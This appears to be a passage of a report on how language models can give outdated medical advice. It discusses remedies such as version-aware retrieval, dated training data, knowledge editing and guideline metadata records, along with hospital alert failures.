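Guan and colleagues also gave two models tools to search the medical literature when answering the questions about changed guidelines. The tools were ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, and Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the same model without tools in brackets.

| Model and tool | Current guideline | Historical guideline |
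|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 (−1.2) | 30.9 (+3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 (+1.1) | 29.6 (+2.2) |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 (+5.6) | 51.9 (+14.1) |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 (−3.2) | 43.6 (+5.9) |

With 721 questions, changes of three or four points could easily be chance. GPT-5's gains with ToolUniverse are probably real, but it still missed nearly half the historical questions. That is a weak result, because each question names the guideline and its year, which is much more detail than a typical patient would give.

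Guan and colleagues mainly blame wrong answers on conflicts between the documents the tools found. In the case they describe, a search of medical papers returned the right guideline, but a web search added other sources and the model answered incorrectly. They do not count how often this happened, so other causes may matter as much.

### Deployed products

All these results come from experiments. A brief search in December 2026 found no documented case of a medical or general chatbot in public use giving a patient or doctor outdated advice, or of harm from such advice.

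CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a related problem, found in a February 2025 audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The researchers worded questions to steer the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards, so the result does not show how often ordinary users get poor answers. An answer can also be poor for many reasons besides relying on an old guideline.

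A man suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a near-fatal blood clot in the lung, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. He says ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but later played down his symptoms and told him during a dizzy spell that he would recover with time. His allegations concern false reassurance, not withdrawn medical advice.

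Outdated advice from a chatbot could harm patients without anyone recognising it. Someone would have to keep the chatbot's answer, notice that it matched an old guideline, and show that the patient would have done better with the current one. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has no comparison group, as was also true of the doctors who prescribed heart rhythm drugs in the 1980s.

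## Marking and replacing withdrawn advice

Ahmed and colleagues found that large models can avoid superseded advice when the prompt includes the date it lapsed, but somebody has to record that date. Medical publishers label many withdrawn documents, but the labels mostly apply to whole documents, and advice often changes one recommendation at a time. Among the technical remedies, search that filters by version has the best results so far, though these come only from software manuals and British laws. Changing a model's weights is riskier because it can damage other answers.

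### What to record

To find the advice that applies to a patient, a system needs a record of who issued each piece of advice, which question it addresses, and which patients and places it covers. The system also needs the dates the advice took effect and lapsed, and the document that replaced it.

The publication date is a poor substitute for all this. Suppose a British heart society published a guideline in January 2020 that recommends a beta-blocker for everyone after a heart attack. On 1 November 2026 it publishes a second edition, which limits the drug to patients with an ejection fraction below 50%. The new edition covers only patients whose blocked artery doctors have reopened, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The records for this invented guideline would be:

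| | First edition, artery reopened | First edition, artery not reopened | Second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and place | Heart society, UK | Heart society, UK | Heart society, UK |
| Question | Beta-blocker after a heart attack? | Beta-blocker after a heart attack? | Beta-blocker after a heart attack? |
| Patients | Artery reopened | Artery not reopened | Artery reopened |
| Advice | Yes | Yes | Only if ejection fraction is below 50% |
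| Start | 10 January 2020 | 10 January 2020 | 1 January 2027 |
| End | 31 December 2026 | None | None |
| Replaced by | Second edition | Nothing | Nothing |

A system that always uses the newest edition would be wrong about a patient with a reopened artery who leaves hospital on 5 December 2026, because the first edition still applies. It would also be wrong about anyone whose artery stays blocked, and about whether a doctor followed the guideline in 2023. A system that uses the records can pick the row that matches the patient and covers the date of treatment.

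The second edition replaced only part of the first, so the first needs two rows, and the records have to describe recommendations rather than documents. Some advice, such as the older American vaccine schedule, also needs more than one period of validity. The schedule that briefly replaced it needs a record too, since a doctor reading a child's notes from February 2026 may want to know what the CDC recommended then.

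Some changes of wording don't need a new record. When Bergamaschi and colleagues compared editions of BMJ Best Practice, they kept a difference only if it would change a doctor's concrete decision, such as the choice of test, drug or dose. A hospital could use the same rule to decide which revisions need a new record.

FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, has fields for most of this information. A decision rule in FHIR must have a status (draft, active, retired or unknown). It can also have a publisher, the place and patient group it is meant for, a period of use, and links to its predecessor and successor. Because these fields are optional, a retired rule may have no link to its successor.

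### What publishers do

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) labels old documents in its search results. Its guideline on weight management services, PH53, is marked as updated and replaced by guideline NG246. A briefing on a product for rehabilitation after joint replacement has a note that NICE withdrew it because of factual inaccuracies.

The reason for a withdrawal matters when someone reads old records. A replaced guideline may have been the best advice of its day, so it is a fair standard for judging treatment from that time. A document withdrawn for factual errors was a poor guide even when it was new.

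Some pages link to both the guideline they replaced and the one that replaced them. One NICE guideline replaced CG1 and was later replaced by CG178, so a program that lands on any of the three could follow the links to the latest. Links can also mislead. NICE (2023) lists a planned guideline that "will partially update" earlier guidance, but NICE discontinued the project in May 2023. A program that read only the first line would wrongly mark some advice as superseded.

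According to *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), software can get NICE's guidelines through a programming interface. Superseded versions have been harder to get. In 2013, researchers comparing updated NICE guidelines with the originals had to request the originals internally because they were no longer on the website. Taking old editions down keeps people from following them by mistake, but it also removes the public record of what doctors were once told.

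The American Academy of Pediatrics sets an end date for its policies in advance, as it did for its policy on safe sleep. The date at least prompts a review, although the advice to put babies on their backs will not become wrong on that day. At the other extreme, American heart guidelines dropped 67 strong recommendations without comment.

Living guidelines could shorten delays like the one over beta-blockers, because their committees revise individual recommendations as evidence comes in instead of waiting for the next full edition. One document can then contain advice from many dates, so the date on its cover is even less useful, and each recommendation needs its own revision history.

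Researchers who study changes in guidelines have had to reconstruct much of this history. Zeng and colleagues found that some of the links Guan and colleagues made with a language model were wrong. Publishers know which document replaces which, so they could supply these links far more reliably.

### Search that follows versions

*VersionRAG* describes a search system built around such links. It works in four steps:

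1. It groups the versions of each document, puts them in order, and tags every passage with its document and version.
2. It compares each version with the next and stores the differences as separate entries.
3. When a question comes in, a language model identifies the document and version it concerns, or recognises that it is about a change.
4. The system then searches only passages from the right version, or looks up the stored change.

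The second step finds changes that no document mentions. For example, a feature may first appear in version 3.13 of a software manual without being labeled as new. The same step could detect recommendations that a guideline committee dropped without saying so.

The researchers tested the system on 869 questions about software and 547 about five amended British laws. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-5.4 mini:

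| Search method | Software | British law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search by meaning | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| Version-aware search, without stored changes | 87.4 | 70.4 |
| Version-aware search, with stored changes | 94.4 | 74.8 |

Most of the gain comes from knowing the version. In a separate comparison on the software questions, a plain filter on version tags scored 85.5%, and the more elaborate system without stored changes scored 86.1%, so a hospital could get much of the benefit from good labels and a simple filter. The stored changes help mainly with questions about changes that no document mentions, where they raised accuracy from 59% to 86%.

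The system also worked fairly well when the archive was missing versions. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, it identified the exact version of a change for just 19.6% of 107 questions, but it correctly placed the change between two of the remaining versions in 85.0% of cases. For a guideline with missing editions, an answer like "the advice changed between 2006 and 2012" would still be useful.

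These results don't show how well the method would work on medical reversals. Many of the software questions name a version, but patients rarely name a guideline or its edition. The system also assumes that versions follow one another in a single line, which is wrong when a court reinstates an earlier schedule. It has no separate place for regional editions, and it cannot match a phrase like "in the third quarter of 2023" to a software version.

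*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes a record with start and end dates and links to earlier and later versions. In a test on artificial company policies, the system ranked the right passage first for 62.0% of questions, compared with 31.0% for ordinary search. Outdated answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%.

Its default settings would suit medicine badly, however. A quarter of each document's score depends on freshness, which is calculated like this for a document still in force:

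freshness = 2^(−age in days / 30)

A document outside its period of validity gets a fixed freshness score of 0.05. A valid document scores lower than that after about 130 days, so it then counts as less fresh than an expired one. The academy's advice on safe sleep is more than four years old and would score almost zero. A hospital would have to make the 30-day half-life much longer, or stop penalising age while the advice is in force. Preferring newer documents helped only a little anyway when Ahmed and colleagues tried it.

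### Training on dated text

Developers could also put a date in front of each training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) proposed this method and found that it helped a model memorise facts that change.

A more recent idea is to train on texts in date order instead of shuffling them. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6 billion weights in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. The model trained in date order had more up-to-date knowledge than the one trained on shuffled text, and about the same general ability. However, the ordered text ran to 2025 and the shuffled text only to 2024, which may explain part of the difference between the final models. Most of the test questions were about sports and awards.

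A model may lose older knowledge as it gains newer knowledge. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on yearly records of invented people who changed jobs and cities. Models trained in date order did well on the latest records but lost information from earlier years. Models trained on shuffled records with dates could answer questions about any year.

Zhao and Zhu explain this by how much a model gains from paying attention to the year:

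value of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

Suppose a training set contains 500 passages from 2008 with the old blood sugar target and 500 from 2026 with the new one. If each batch mixes the two equally, a model that ignores the year can do no better than give each target a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Using the year can reduce the loss to 0. If the passages are in date order, the model trains first on only the old target and later on only the new one. It can then reach a loss of 0 in each batch without using the year, so training does little to teach it when each target applied.

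Date order did help these models learn a later change, which took 27 to 58% fewer training steps. Zhao and Zhu combined the two approaches by shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in order. The resulting model answered questions about both past and present well, and needed 16 to 44% fewer steps per update than a fully shuffled one. This looks like the best option for a medical model that has to read old patient records. But the invented people had a complete, dated record for every year, and medical web pages are much messier.

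In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six separate models, each on a different two-year span of web text from 2013 to 2024. To answer a question about 2016, the system uses only models trained on text up to that year, so later advice cannot affect the answer. The combined system averaged 49.6% on general tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text.

Faro and colleagues sorted pages by when a program copied them from the web, which is often long after they were written. A page from 2008 that was still online in 2024 could be in the newest group. The method therefore keeps new advice out of the older models, but the newest model's training data can still include old advice.

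Developers can also continue training an existing model on recent text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models. Five improved on questions about news from after their training cutoff, and five improved on questions about older news. General ability hardly changed.

The averages don't show losses on individual questions. On true-or-false questions about recent news, one model got 25.3% newly right and 13.1% newly wrong. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, but a hospital would still need to check which medical answers had changed. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in the new data were absent from earlier collections. Öncel and colleagues think the repeated pages helped the models retain older knowledge. When a guideline has been reversed, such repetition could reinforce the old advice.

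None of these experiments tested medical reversals.

### Editing the weights

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact without retraining the whole model. Some methods alter the weights that seem to hold the fact. Others leave the original weights alone and store the correction in an added memory, which the model uses when a question seems to match it.

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of updating five small models with 283 findings from 2025 onwards that compared cancer treatments. These findings were new rather than reversals of earlier advice. One might be that drug combination A works less well than B for a certain cancer. The researchers asked the models about a finding in its original words, then reworded the question, swapped the two treatments, and finally asked for an open comparison or a treatment recommendation.

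The best editing method, MEMOIR, raised accuracy by 60 percentage points on the original question and 51 on the reworded one, but only 14 when the treatments were swapped. It did not help with open comparisons or recommendations. GRACE, another editing method, gained 46 points on the original question and almost nothing on the reworded one. Further training on the new findings carried over somewhat better, with average gains of 49 points on the original question, 36 on the reworded one and 19 on the swapped one, but it did not help with the open questions either.

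Doctors and patients rarely use the exact words of an update, so the gain on the original question is weak evidence of usefulness in practice. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) likewise found that editing only the final answer often led to superficial memorisation, and that editing the reasoning behind the answer worked better.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. MEMOIR's gain fell by 32 points as later updates accumulated. Two methods that change weights directly, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, damaged general abilities and answers about other cancers. AlphaEdit also lowered accuracy by 9 points on the questions it was supposed to fix.

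Huang and colleagues also found that editing a small model to reflect current cancer guidelines seriously damaged it. Its score on a test of realistic clinical tasks fell from 0.247 to 0.087 with AlphaEdit and to 0.099 with another editing method. Ordinary further training did better when the researchers presented several similar patients together and asked the model to match each to the right answer. Accuracy on cancer staging rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, and the score on the clinical tasks rose slightly to 0.263. The training contrasted current advice with whatever wrong answer the model had given, which was not necessarily an old guideline.

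A guideline revision often changes several linked facts. If a committee raises a blood sugar target, the threshold for starting insulin and the definition of good control may have to change too. *MedREK* (2025) points out that most methods for editing a model's medical knowledge handle one fact at a time.

Editing is particularly risky for questions about the past. If an edit replaces "80 to 110" with "140 to 180" regardless of date, the model may give the new target for a patient treated in 2005, and its answer may wrongly imply that the doctor ignored the guideline. Preference fine-tuning carries the same risk if every training example rejects the old answer. A medical edit should therefore cover both periods, and its makers should test the model on questions about each.

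Putting the right document in the prompt avoids these problems because it leaves the weights unchanged. Given the correct evidence, the models in MedKIT gained roughly 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, including the open ones. With keyword search alone, they gained only 11 points on the original question, partly because the right evidence was among the top three results only about 40% of the time.

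### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Hospitals have long used simpler software that depends on up-to-date medical advice. Their record systems contain rules that, for example, remind doctors to order a test when a patient takes a certain drug. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes how such rules failed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

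A software rule that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, stopped working when another system changed the drug's internal code. A reminder to test children for lead stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. The advice was still right in both cases, but doctors no longer received it. Of the chief medical information officers who answered a survey, 93% had seen at least one malfunction in this kind of software.

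Doctors notice a wrong alert more easily than a missing one. A chatbot with a guideline library could also fail unnoticed if a publisher renumbered a document and broke the link to its replacement, because the chatbot would keep giving fluent answers from the old edition. A hospital could catch this by asking the chatbot the same test questions after every change to the library or the model, including some about reversed advice and some about what applied in earlier years.
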